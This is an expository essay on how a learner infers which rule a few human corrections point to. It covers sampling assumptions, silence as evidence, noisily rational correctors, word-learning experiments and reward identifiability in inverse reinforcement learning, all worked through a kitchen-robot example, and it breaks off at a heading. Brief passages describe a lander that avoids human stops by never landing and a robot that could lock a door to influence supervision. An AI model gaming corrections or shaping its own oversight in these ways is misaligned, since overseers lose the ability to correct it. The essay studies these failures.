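# Which Constraint a Learner Infers from a Few Human Corrections

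## Why a few corrections fit many rules

Learning from corrections is a way of teaching robots and software agents in which a person watches the system work and objects when it does something wrong. The person may push a robot's arm, take over the steering wheel, complain aloud or edit the result. People supervise apprentices in much the same way. Correcting takes less effort than giving a demonstration, which is an example of the whole task done acceptably, but it also gives the learner less information. (A learner here is any person, robot, model or agent that changes its behavior after a correction.) A correction marks one piece of behavior as wrong without specifying what was wrong with it, so the learner can't tell from the correction alone where else the same fault would occur.

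### Three stops in a kitchen

Suppose a kitchen robot carries a knife from the drawer to the chopping board. Its path runs past the end of the counter, where a person is standing, and the person stops the robot. The robot tries twice more that day, with the same knife and the same person in the same place, and the person stops it both times. What should the robot avoid from now on?

Three features are enough to show the trouble, a feature being any measurable property of a situation on which a rule can depend. Is the robot at the counter end? Is a person near? Is it holding something sharp? The answers give eight possible situations, and all three stops fell in just one of them, the one with three yeses. A constraint is a rule that forbids some situations or actions whatever else they would gain. At least four constraints fit what happened:

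- L (location): never pass the counter end. This forbids four of the eight situations.
- P (people): never pass close to people. This also forbids four.
- S (sharp): never pass close to people with a sharp object. This forbids two.
- E (exact): avoid only this exact combination of place, person and sharp object. This forbids one.

The three stops don't favor S, even though most readers will think it the obvious answer. The count of four is also low, because any set of forbidden situations that includes the corrected one fits equally well, and there are 128 such sets. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty with robots: "A single correction changes many features."

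The candidate rules differ in scope, the set of situations to which a rule applies, and mistakes about scope have different consequences. A robot that adopts L takes the longer route even when carrying a tea towel. A robot that adopts P will not bring anybody a mug, and one that adopts E still carries the knife past the same person a meter further along.

### Where the examples come from

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far evidence should move a learner between candidates. Each rule *h* starts with a prior probability *p(h)*. Each also makes the observed corrections *X* more or less probable, and that quantity, *p(X | h)*, is the likelihood. The probability of the rule after the corrections is

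*p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)*,

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Start the four kitchen rules level, at 0.25 each. Everything then turns on the likelihood, and the likelihood turns on how the learner supposes that the examples arose.

In this example, the robot reached the end of the counter by a route that did not depend on the rule the person had in mind. All four rules made a stop there equally probable, so the likelihoods cancel and each rule's probability stays at 0.25, even after three hundred such stops. Psychologists use the term "weak sampling" for the assumption that the rule has no influence on which cases the learner sees.

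Suppose instead that the person wants to teach the robot what is off limits and stages three examples, picking each at random from the forbidden situations. This is called strong sampling, and *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* gives the likelihood of *n* examples under it as 1/|*h*|ⁿ, where |*h*| is the number of situations the rule forbids. If L were the true rule, the teacher would have had four situations to choose from, and the probability of picking the one shown all three times would be 1 in 64. The probability is the same under P, 1 in 8 under S, and 1 under E. Dividing each probability by their total gives 0.865 for E, 0.108 for S, and 0.014 each for L and P.

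According to the size principle, if examples are drawn from a rule's own set, the smallest set that contains them all gains the most support, and its advantage grows with each example. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found evidence for this across varied datasets, though they consider it far from settled whether the principle is a general law of cognition.

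Real learners can hold a mix of the two assumptions. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee model this mix with a parameter θ, the probability that any given example came from the rule's own set, and report that people differ widely in where they fall between the extremes. They also point out that repeated observations may be copies of one another. A cautious robot might well count three stops at one counter as a single example. The kitchen numbers under these assumptions are as follows.

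| How the learner thinks the three corrections arose | E | S | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the rule (θ = 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| From the forbidden set, but the three count as one | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Each with an even chance of coming from the forbidden set (θ = 0.5) | 0.803 | 0.138 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| All from the forbidden set (θ = 1) | 0.865 | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

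Wherever the table doesn't show a tie, it favors E, which hardly anyone would call a sensible rule. The same thing happens in Tenenbaum's number game. People shown 16, 8, 2 and 64 as examples of a hidden concept settle on the powers of two, though Tenenbaum notes that this answer is "in no way logically implied by the data". The concept "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" also fits the examples, and it has a higher likelihood because it contains fewer numbers. People still choose the powers of two because the alternative is implausible from the start, and Tenenbaum's model leaves it out of the list of candidates altogether.

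The robot therefore needs a prior that favors S. Suppose it begins by thinking S is fifty times as probable as E, because people seldom care about one exact combination of place, company and cutlery. Three staged corrections favor E by 8 to 1, which leaves the odds at 6.25 to 1 for S. If the teacher continues in the same way, E is ahead after six identical examples in all. This makes some sense, since a teacher who meant S would probably have staged one somewhere else by then.

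### When the person does nothing

Later the robot carries a mug past the same person at the same place, and the person lets it go by. Rules L and P forbid that pass, but S and E permit it. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), which studies a driving robot, treats the absence of a correction as evidence. It assumes the robot's behavior was "good enough" whenever the expert does not take over. Using both the expert's interventions and their absence, the system learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

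How strongly the silent mug pass counts as evidence depends on how reliably people object. Suppose they object to 80% of violations and never to anything permitted. Silence then has probability 0.2 under L and P and 1 under S and E. With equal priors, and situations that arise independently of the rule, S and E rise to 0.417 each and L and P fall to 0.083 each. A second silent pass moves S and E to 0.481 each and L and P to 0.019 each. More mugs can't distinguish S from E, because both rules permit them all. Distinguishing them requires a knife near a person in another part of the room.

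The 80% is an invented figure, and measured rates depend on what the robot can notice. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded how people responded when it went wrong. People reacted after 98% of its 43 errors, but they smiled about as often when nothing was wrong, so a robot could not treat a smile as an objection. They physically helped the robot in 44% of errors and never at other times, and they spoke to it in 14%. If a kitchen robot detected only speech addressed to it, the mug pass would barely count as evidence, with S and E at 0.27 each and L and P at 0.23 each. If it detected physical help instead, those values would be 0.32 and 0.18. The first reaction also took about 19 seconds on average, with a very wide spread, so a robot that listens for five seconds will often record silence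 when a reaction is still coming. People may react faster to errors with knives, since a spoiled coffee endangers nobody.

The rate of correction also varies for the same person. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that people withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot and give unnecessary ones to a highly competent one. Sometimes nobody is checking. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's article on Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, reports that new users give the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. If the person at the counter has their back turned, they will stay silent whichever of the four rules is correct, so their silence about the mug pass is no evidence for any of them.

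Silence can even be evidence of a fault. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes a trainer by two numbers: how often the trainer does not respond to an action that seems correct, and how often the trainer does not respond to one that seems wrong. Someone who trains dogs with treats may reward nine correct actions in ten and ignore nine wrong ones in ten. If the robot's owner has those habits and judges each action accurately, the unanswered mug pass raises L and P to 0.45 each and lowers S and E to 0.05 each, which is the opposite of the earlier conclusion from the same event.

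In volunteer studies by Loftin and colleagues, trainers rewarded good actions and mostly left bad ones unanswered in 125 of 227 sessions, and mainly punished in 6. The researchers had recruited people with experience of dog training, which surely raised the number of sessions that relied on reward. Among paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, most trainers responded to both right and wrong actions. One of Loftin and colleagues' algorithms estimates the trainer's habits as it learns, which seems prudent.

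*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) offers some support for the simpler reading, that silence means approval. Its 26 teachers judged recorded moves in a Pac-Man game and were silent 30% of the time on average. Treating silence as approval improved learning, even when the experimenters had told the teachers that the game character would take silence as criticism. But the recorded play was much better than random, so a learner would have gained from treating nearly every move as approved.

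### People who choose well most of the time

A fixed objection rate is crude in another respect. People are likelier to step in when more is at stake, and they sometimes stop things that were fine. The usual way to allow for both is the noisily rational model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to bring many kinds of human feedback under one formula. It needs a reward function, which scores situations and actions and whose total the agent tries to make large. The probability that a person chooses some behavior is then

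*p(behavior) ∝ exp(β × reward)*.

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better options, and β sets how much more likely. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the chance of an error approaches zero.

The formula applies to stopping a robot if the learner considers what the person could have done instead. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between halting it where it is and letting it carry on. For example, halting might have a reward of −1 because of the delay, while carrying on has a reward of 0 if the true rule permits the pass and −2 if the rule forbids it. With β = 1, the person would stop a forbidden pass with probability 0.73 and a permitted one with probability 0.27. With β = 3, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05.

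These numbers change what the robot can conclude from the mug. Starting from equal priors, a silent pass puts S and E at 0.37 each and L and P at 0.13 each if β is 1. If β is 3, S and E rise to 0.48 each and L and P fall to 0.02 each. If the person is careless, with a β of 1, but the robot assumes 3, it nearly rules out L and P on evidence that should only have made them less likely. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that estimating β from the person's behavior helps to avoid this error.

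No value of β can correct every mismatch, because some human errors are systematic. A short-sighted person, for example, gives less weight to what the robot's path will lead to ten seconds later. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), the inferred rewards were much worse when the learner assumed the noisily rational model but people erred in other ways. Knowing the kind of error often improved them greatly, even when the learner had its degree wrong.

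Timing is another weak point. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks. They tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress or had lost ground. Relative to the best action available, the robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as the actions people let pass, though the usual account is that people step in when the current action is poor. The paper's simulated supervisor, built on this pattern, ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did.

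In the kitchen, this would mean that a person who stops the robot may be reacting to what it did over the last several seconds. If the robot had lingered at the end of the counter with its knife, the person may have stopped it out of impatience, a reason that none of the four rules captures. It is unclear how far the finding applies to dangerous situations, because nobody stood within reach of the simulated robot. People may well respond faster to a blade moving toward someone's ribs than to a stalled grasp.

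### What the corrections settle and what the learner adds

What the data can establish is different from what a learner adopts when the data leave the rule undecided. Given some account of how people correct, the data determine which candidate rules remain possible, and with what odds. A rule is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would single it out. If we assume only that situations arise independently of the rule, stops at the counter with a knife do not identify any of the four rules, however cleverly the robot reasons. The robot still has to act, so it will follow some rule or blend of rules whether or not the evidence justifies it. Whatever makes it prefer one candidate over another at that point is its inductive bias.

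*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) separates the two questions mathematically by examining which policies, or mappings from what an agent observes to what it does, minimize human stops. If a supervisor stops every action that departs from the single best policy, only that policy minimizes stops. If the supervisor stops only one bad action in one situation, a great many policies do, including some that never do the job. In the paper's example, the supervisor halts a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid being halted either by landing gently or by never coming down.

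A learner needs some further basis for choosing among the rules that fit its corrections. A lander trained only to avoid stops learned to stay in the air. The method that Pronovost and colleagues propose also keeps the lander close to its policy from before the corrections. With the same supervision, that lander landed. They show that, in the limit where avoiding stops takes absolute priority, their method amounts to rewarding the agent for actions its old policy favored, whereas the simpler method rewards it only for keeping its choices varied. Their method assumes that the old policy already captured something useful about the task.

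Learners that nobody designed for this task also have biases. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) tested o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on the number game. Given a single number, people extended the concept to its neighbors and to numbers that shared a property with it, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number itself. Of the variants that Bazigaran and Sohn fitted, the one closest to o1-mini had no prior and only maximized the likelihood. A kitchen robot that worked this way, and was told that the person had staged the examples, would adopt E, the narrowest rule on the list. The model is now old, and the result is no guide to its successors, but it shows that two learners can infer different concepts from the same examples.

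Bias can also enter before the robot weighs any candidates. A robot whose sensors do not register what is in its gripper cannot represent S or E, so it can only learn L, P or something cruder, however many mugs it carries without being corrected. All four robots, including this one, would look perfectly obedient as long as they were holding the knife and the person was standing at the counter. To find out which rule a robot has adopted, an observer needs a generalization probe, a test situation in which the candidate rules prescribe different behavior. For example, the observer could hand the robot a mug or move the person to the middle of the room.

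## People who learn a prohibition from a few violations

Somebody who stops a kitchen robot has years of practice correcting other people, and probably expects the robot to take a correction as a person would. The meaning of a correction therefore depends partly on what people infer from a few examples. Psychologists have studied this inference mostly with words, whose scope can be as unclear as that of prohibitions. A child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals, much as a robot stopped while carrying a knife could take the correction to cover that knife, all blades or everything it carries.

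### One example or three

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) taught 22 students made-up words. The students saw photographs of one or three objects with a name such as "fep", then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose 96% of the closest matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the things of the same everyday kind (other dogs) and 9% of the wider class (other animals). After three examples, such as three Dalmatians, they chose 95%, 16% and 1%.

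The two extra Dalmatians ruled out no meaning that the first had left open. Xu and Tenenbaum explain the change by the size principle, which says that three Dalmatians would be an unlikely sample if the examples were drawn from all dogs. Varied examples had the opposite effect. Three dogs of different breeds raised the rate at which people chose other dogs to 91%, and three different animals led people to pick 87% of the remaining animals.

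A further experiment, with 36 children aged three and four, bears more directly on the kitchen example. The experimenter either named one object three times or named three similar objects once each. Children then extended the word to other things of the same everyday kind 40% of the time after seeing one object and 6% after seeing three. Both groups had heard the word three times, so the larger number of objects narrowed the meaning they inferred. Three stops with the same knife, person and counter are much like one object named three times. If people treat corrections as these children treated words, they will count the three stops as one example and generalize fairly freely.

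Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), however, found that adults narrowed a word's meaning after three examples even when the three were identical. But three identical peppers in a picture are still three separate objects, whereas the robot's owner has only one knife.

### Examples that arrive one at a time

Corrections rarely arrive side by side, as the Dalmatians did. In *Learning Words*, the psychologists Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected that showing the examples together had caused the narrowing, because people compare fine details more readily when they see objects together. They repeated the experiment with adults, first showing the examples together and then one at a time for a second each. The table gives the share of same-kind objects (the other dogs) that people chose.

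| Experiment | After one example | After several similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults, shown together | 76% | 16% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children, one object named three times or three objects named once | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, three shown together | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, three shown in sequence | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, six shown in sequence | 40% | 52% |

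People extended the word more widely after seeing three examples in sequence than after seeing one. If they were following the size principle, six examples should have narrowed the word's meaning even more, but they did not. Had this result held up, it would have cast doubt on using the size principle to predict how people learn from corrections, which also come in sequence, hours or days apart.

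Later experiments have mostly not supported it. Goldberg and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of trial and found the usual narrowing with both kinds of display. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying the timing and three details of procedure that had differed between the two earlier teams. They reproduced both teams' results and found that the order of the trials explained the difference. When people saw the single examples first, three examples narrowed the meaning by well over one standard deviation, whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence. When the three-example trials came first, as they had in the sequential experiments of Spencer and colleagues, the effect vanished or slightly reversed.

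Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three chili peppers took the later, single chili for a fourth, even when the new trial used a different made-up word. The small reversal is harder to explain because it appeared only with sequential display, and they call their own explanation highly speculative. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues offer a rival account in *Learning Words in Space and Time*. Their simulation of interacting groups of neurons reproduces the reversal, which the Bayesian model cannot do. They tuned it on two of the experiments by Spencer and colleagues, and it then matched the third without further adjustment. However, all three experiments come from the same team, and it is still unclear whether the simulation can explain why trial order matters so much.

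The order effect may be the more useful finding for corrections. People carry examples over from one episode to the next, even when the experimenter meant the episodes to be separate. If a colleague stops someone on Monday for carrying a knife past a child, that person may interpret an objection to a pair of scissors on Tuesday as the next example in the same series.

### Causing harm and allowing it

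Prohibitions, unlike nouns, can differ in whether they cover only what the robot causes or also what it allows. A rule about blades might only forbid the robot from bringing a knife close to someone, or it might also forbid the robot from leaving a knife where someone is about to lean.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, tested which version of a rule people infer. Participants read sample violations and then judged whether new cases broke the rule too. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a commentary on the study, when the samples showed a person doing something that caused a certain outcome, participants extended the rule to other actions that caused other outcomes of the same sort, but not to people who merely failed to prevent such an outcome. They applied the rule to omissions only if the samples had included omissions.

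Moral philosophers have long argued about where the distinction between causing and allowing an outcome comes from, and some psychologists trace it to an inborn moral grammar or to emotional reactions. Nichols derives it from the size principle. As May (2023) explains in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, the outcomes a person causes are a subset of those the person causes or allows. If every violation a child hears about is an action, the narrower rule, which prohibits only causing the outcome, is more likely to be correct.

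Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that a single sample violation was enough for people in the 2016 study to infer the narrower rule. The size principle gives only weak support for that inference. If half of all the relevant outcomes are caused and half allowed, one caused outcome favors the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols propose that people infer the rule so quickly because of a learned bias, though an inborn one would also explain it. On their account, most of the rules people have met forbid actions, so people expect the next one to do the same. That expectation is a Bayesian prior, and a robot would have to acquire it too.

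Physical corrections complicate the argument because a push or a stop can only interrupt something the robot is doing. A person can't halt a robot's failure to move a knife away from the edge of the table, for example. A record of pushes will therefore contain no corrections of omissions, whichever version of the rule the person has in mind, and a careful learner should infer nothing from their absence. Parents can complain about omissions as easily as about actions, so a child has more reason to notice when they complain only about actions.

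*Learning social rules* accepts that narrow generalization makes sense for arbitrary rules, and even for laws, but objects to it for moral ones. People can ask what a rule is for and extend it as far as its purpose goes. On this view, a law with a loophole is badly made because it misses cases that its purpose covers. If the owner wants nobody to get cut, leaving a knife within a toddler's reach is as bad as carrying one past the toddler. The objection is about how people ought to learn, so it doesn't dispute the experimental result. It still matters here because a corrector who has a purpose in mind may expect the learner to infer it from the same few corrections.

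May adds that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and unwashed dishes, and that a theory of moral learning has to explain how people come to recognize those too. He also doubts that a rule always needs new samples to widen. American attitudes toward gay people changed quickly across age groups and religious denominations, and he thinks this happened more because people noticed that how they treated a gay daughter or friend was inconsistent with how they judged everyone else than because of new instruction. A person may extend a correction to new cases weeks later without being corrected again.

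### When the other person is teaching

The made-up words came from somebody who knew what they meant, which affected how broadly learners extended them. In a companion study by Xu and Tenenbaum, which Spencer and colleagues describe, learners who picked the further examples themselves extended the word more broadly than learners whose examples came from a teacher. Lewis and Frank, drawing on that study and their own earlier replication of it, report that learners narrowed the word's meaning only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples. In the kitchen, the robot chose the occasion for the correction by taking its knife past the counter, so a person in its place would have little reason to narrow the rule to that counter.

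People also behave differently when they are teaching than when they are just doing a task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had people move through a grid of colored tiles, some of which were safe and some of which carried a penalty. People who knew that a learner would watch them chose routes that revealed more about which colors were safe, even where a more direct route would have been better for them. Standard algorithms that infer a reward from behavior learned more from these routes, although nobody had designed the algorithms for teaching.

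People also seem to use rewards and punishments to communicate. In *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train a learner, such as a virtual dog, to follow a path. People praised steps in the right direction, including steps back onto the path after a detour. A learner that only collected praise could therefore earn more by repeatedly leaving the path and returning than by reaching the end. People kept giving this feedback, which makes sense if they meant each reward as a message ("yes, that way").

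A learner that assumes it is being taught can infer more from each correction. Suppose the owner stops the robot once, as it carries a knife past someone in the middle of the room. Of the four kitchen rules, only P (avoid people) and S (avoid people when holding something sharp) forbid this. A literal learner assumes that the situation merely came up, so it gives P and S a probability of 0.5 each. A pedagogic learner assumes that the owner chose the situation in order to teach. An owner who meant P could have used a mug instead, which would have identified the rule. An owner who meant S had no clearer example than a knife away from the counter. If the owner chooses each situation with probability proportional to the belief a literal learner would then have in the true rule, this stop has probability 0.67 under S and 0.22 under P. The pedagogic learner therefore gives S a probability of 0.75,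 compared with 0.67 if it assumed that the owner had drawn a forbidden situation at random.

That extra confidence is justified only if the owner staged the stop. If the robot happened to be holding a knife, and the owner dislikes having the robot near people at all, the pedagogic robot will probably conclude that the knife was the problem and come near people again with a mug.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer for a robot that doesn't know. They treat the person and the robot as partners who share one payoff, *U*. A literal robot does as well as possible with a literal person, a teaching person does as well as possible with a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot does as well as possible with a teaching person. It follows that

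*U(literal person, pedagogic robot) ≤ U(literal person, literal robot) ≤ U(teaching person, literal robot) ≤ U(teaching person, pedagogic robot)*.

A robot that wrongly reads a teacher literally (the third pairing) still does at least as well as it would with a literal person, while a robot that wrongly assumes teaching (the first) may do worse than in either case. The proof assumes that a teaching person teaches as the model predicts. Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the human data from *Showing versus Doing*, and the literal robot did better even with people who had been asked to teach. Real teachers are informative, but apparently not in the precise way that the pedagogic robot assumes.

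### The scope a corrector has in mind

None of these experiments had people supervise a robot, stop it three times and then say what they expected it to avoid. The closest evidence is the praise people gave the virtual dog, which suggests that people who correct a learner expect it to interpret their feedback. If they expect it to reason like the participants in the other studies, we can infer some of their expectations.

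An owner who stopped the robot from carrying the knife past someone at the counter would expect it to stop carrying the knife past people elsewhere too. Students shown one Dalmatian generalized to dogs, and repeating the same stop should not narrow the rule to that exact combination of place, person and knife. It is less clear whether the owner expects S or P. English speakers already share the category of dogs, but rules about kitchens have no equally obvious middle level, and the preference for S depends on what people already know about knives.

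The owner would probably not expect the robot to clear away knives that other people had left out, at least not until somebody complained about one. This expectation is the most likely to fail, because an owner who thinks of the rule as a way to prevent cuts may be annoyed that the robot rolled past a knife at the edge of the table.

A staged lesson changes what the owner expects the robot to learn. Suppose the owner hands the robot a knife, walks to the middle of the room and stops it there, then lets it pass with a mug. The owner is deliberately showing that sharpness matters and the counter doesn't, and will expect the robot to have grasped both points after one round. A robot that reads the lesson literally can also infer S, but only because the owner didn't correct it when it carried the mug, and its confidence will depend on how reliably it thinks the owner objects to violations.

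## A reward inferred from perfect behavior

A robot that someone has stopped three times has little information about what that person wants. If it could instead watch an expert carry knives, mugs and tea towels around the kitchen for years, until it could predict what the expert would do in every possible situation, it could tell which of the four kitchen rules the expert follows. It would have seen what the expert does with a mug near people and with a knife at an empty counter. The robot could then copy the expert perfectly, but it might still be unable to infer why the expert made those choices, which would matter once somebody rearranged the kitchen.

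The standard setting for this problem is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. It consists of states *s*, actions *a*, the probability *T(s′ | s, a)* that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, a reward function *r(s, a)*, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of

*r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …*

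Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's policy and looks for the reward the expert was maximizing, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy. Copying the expert is easier, but *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains that the purpose of inferring a reward is to predict the expert's behavior in other environments. A reward that merely reproduces that behavior in the current environment may fail to do this.

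### The rewards that fit a policy

A reward of zero everywhere fits any expert, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. A reward of 1 for doing whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else also fits. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls this degeneracy a key issue and describes the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal.

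Their condition is easiest to follow when the reward *R* depends only on the state. Let *a₁* stand for the expert's action in each state, and let *P* with a subscript be the table of transition probabilities under that action. The value *V* of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so *V = R + γP₁V*, which gives *V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R*. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the expert does, so it drops out of the comparison between actions, as Oh's course slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show. The expert's action is best if no other action leads to better states on average:

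*(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0* for every other action *a*.

These linear inequalities never have just one solution, because doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits, and so does adding two of them together. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that separates the expert's policy most widely from the alternatives, which a standard linear program can find. They offer this as a heuristic, and nothing in the expert's behavior supports this inductive bias over another.

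### Adding a potential

Some of the surplus rewards look nothing like the original. Give every state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add *γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)* to the reward for each move from *s* to *s′*. Along any path the additions come to

*[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …*

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. If the potentials are bounded, the discount shrinks the last term to zero, and only −Φ(*s₀*) remains. Every policy that starts in *s₀* therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This change to the reward is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) show in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that, without more knowledge of the environment, only potential shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

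The danger appears even in a kitchen with three states. A robot has to carry a knife from the drawer to the chopping board. It can go straight there, past a person, or go round by the hall. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be −10 in the hall and 0 in the other two states.

| State | Action | Next state | Plain reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Pass the person | Board | −3 | 0 | −3 |
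| Drawer | Take the hall | Hall | −1 | −9 | −10 |
| Hall | Walk on | Board | −1 | +10 | +9 |
| Board | Stay | Board | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Passing the person is worth −3 under both the plain and the shaped reward. The hall route is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 under the plain reward and −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9 under the shaped reward. The robot takes the hall under either reward, so an observer can never tell the two apart by watching the expert in this kitchen.

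Now suppose the only change to the kitchen is a new door, so that "take the hall" leads directly to the board. The plain reward gives −1 for the hall and −3 for passing the person, so the robot takes the hall, as the expert would. But the shaped reward gives −10 for the hall and −3 for passing the person, so the robot carries the knife past the person. In the old kitchen, the reward for the step out of the hall offset the large penalty for entering it, and the new door removes that step.

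The error comes from writing the shaped reward as a fixed function of state and action. If the learner had kept the formula with *s′* in it, it would have recalculated the added term for the new door and gotten 0 instead of −9. But a learner that infers a table of rewards from behavior has no record of which part of each number came from the potential.

### What an imperfect expert reveals

A learner can infer little about the size of a reward from a flawless expert. If the expert always takes the hall, the reward for passing the person could be −3 or −300. An expert who sometimes passes the person reveals more, because the frequency of these lapses indicates how much worse the expert considers that route.

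Cao and colleagues make this precise with an expert who maximizes the reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, weighted by a number λ. The best policy is then

*π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / λ)*,

where *Q(s, a)* is the long-run value of taking action *a* and then continuing as usual, and *V(s)* is the long-run value of being in state *s*. This is the noisily rational model with β = 1/λ, applied to long-run totals. With λ = 1, the kitchen expert takes the hall 75% of the time. The logarithm of 0.75/0.25 is 1.1, exactly the gap between −1.9 and −3.

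The gap is all that the learner gets, however. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function *v* of the state whatsoever, the reward

*r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)*

produces the observed policy, with *v* as its long-run value. A count of unknowns makes this plausible. With *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only *n(k − 1)* independent numbers. That leaves *n* free, one for each state. The three-state kitchen has four rewards and one informative probability, which leaves three.

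The formula is potential shaping again, with *v* in place of −Φ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who derived it in 2002 while studying how people make choices over time. When the environment's transitions are known, shaping is the only ambiguity left for this noisy expert, but a flawless expert leaves other ambiguity as well, as the −300 shows.

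### A second kitchen or a less patient expert

The learner can also use the door that exposed the shaped reward to tell the two rewards apart, if it can still watch the expert. In the new kitchen, an expert with the plain reward takes the hall 88% of the time, while one with the shaped reward takes it less than 0.1% of the time. Watching an expert who cared less about the future (a lower γ) would help nearly as much, even in the old kitchen. With γ at 0.5, an expert there would take the hall 82% of the time under the plain reward and 8% under the shaped reward.

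Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two experts share a reward but differ enough in their environments or discount factors, their policies determine the reward up to an added constant, which affects no choice. They tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. From each of six random starting guesses, a learner that saw one policy reproduced it almost exactly but recovered the wrong reward. When it also saw the policy for a second discount factor, it recovered the right reward each time, apart from the constant and some numerical error.

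*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two experts differ enough to identify their shared reward. Each expert has an unknown long-run value for every state, so two experts have 2|S| unknowns, where |S| is the number of states. Because both experts must have the same reward, each state and action gives one linear equation in these unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of them are independent. In 100 random problems with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35.

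The little kitchen fails the test because passing requires a rank of 5, and the old and new layouts together give only 4. We can't tell from the expert's choices whether there is a bonus on both actions at the drawer. Neither layout ever brings the robot back there, so the expert would make the same choices with a bonus of 10 as with none. Changing the discount factor doesn't resolve this.

This gap is harmless in many kitchens, but it would matter if the person started sending the robot back to the drawer whenever it came past with a knife. With a bonus of 10, each attempt earns 7, and trying forever is worth 70 after discounting, compared with 8.1 for taking the hall, so the robot would keep walking the knife past the person. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when such a gap matters. Observations from two environments are enough to act optimally in a third exactly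 when watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further.

Some parts of a reward can't be identified from any number of experts. Rolland and colleagues prove that a single exogenous variable, one that changes by itself whatever the agent does, as the weather does, makes the full reward unidentifiable. If people wander in and out of the kitchen regardless of the robot, a reward of 5 for every moment that somebody is present changes none of the robot's choices, so no expert can reveal whether that reward exists. The reward would begin to affect the robot's choices if the robot learned to influence who is present, for example by locking the door.

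Their experiments suggest that a learner can often do better than this. In a grid of 400 states with changing wind, four experts who had faced different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for other wind patterns, although the reward stayed unidentified. In a model of a firm's investment, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. But restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three given quantities (the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment) allowed the learner to identify the weights exactly.

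The theorem takes the list of features as given, so it helps a kitchen robot whose designer has listed the right ones, but not a robot that cannot represent sharpness.

### When the ambiguity matters

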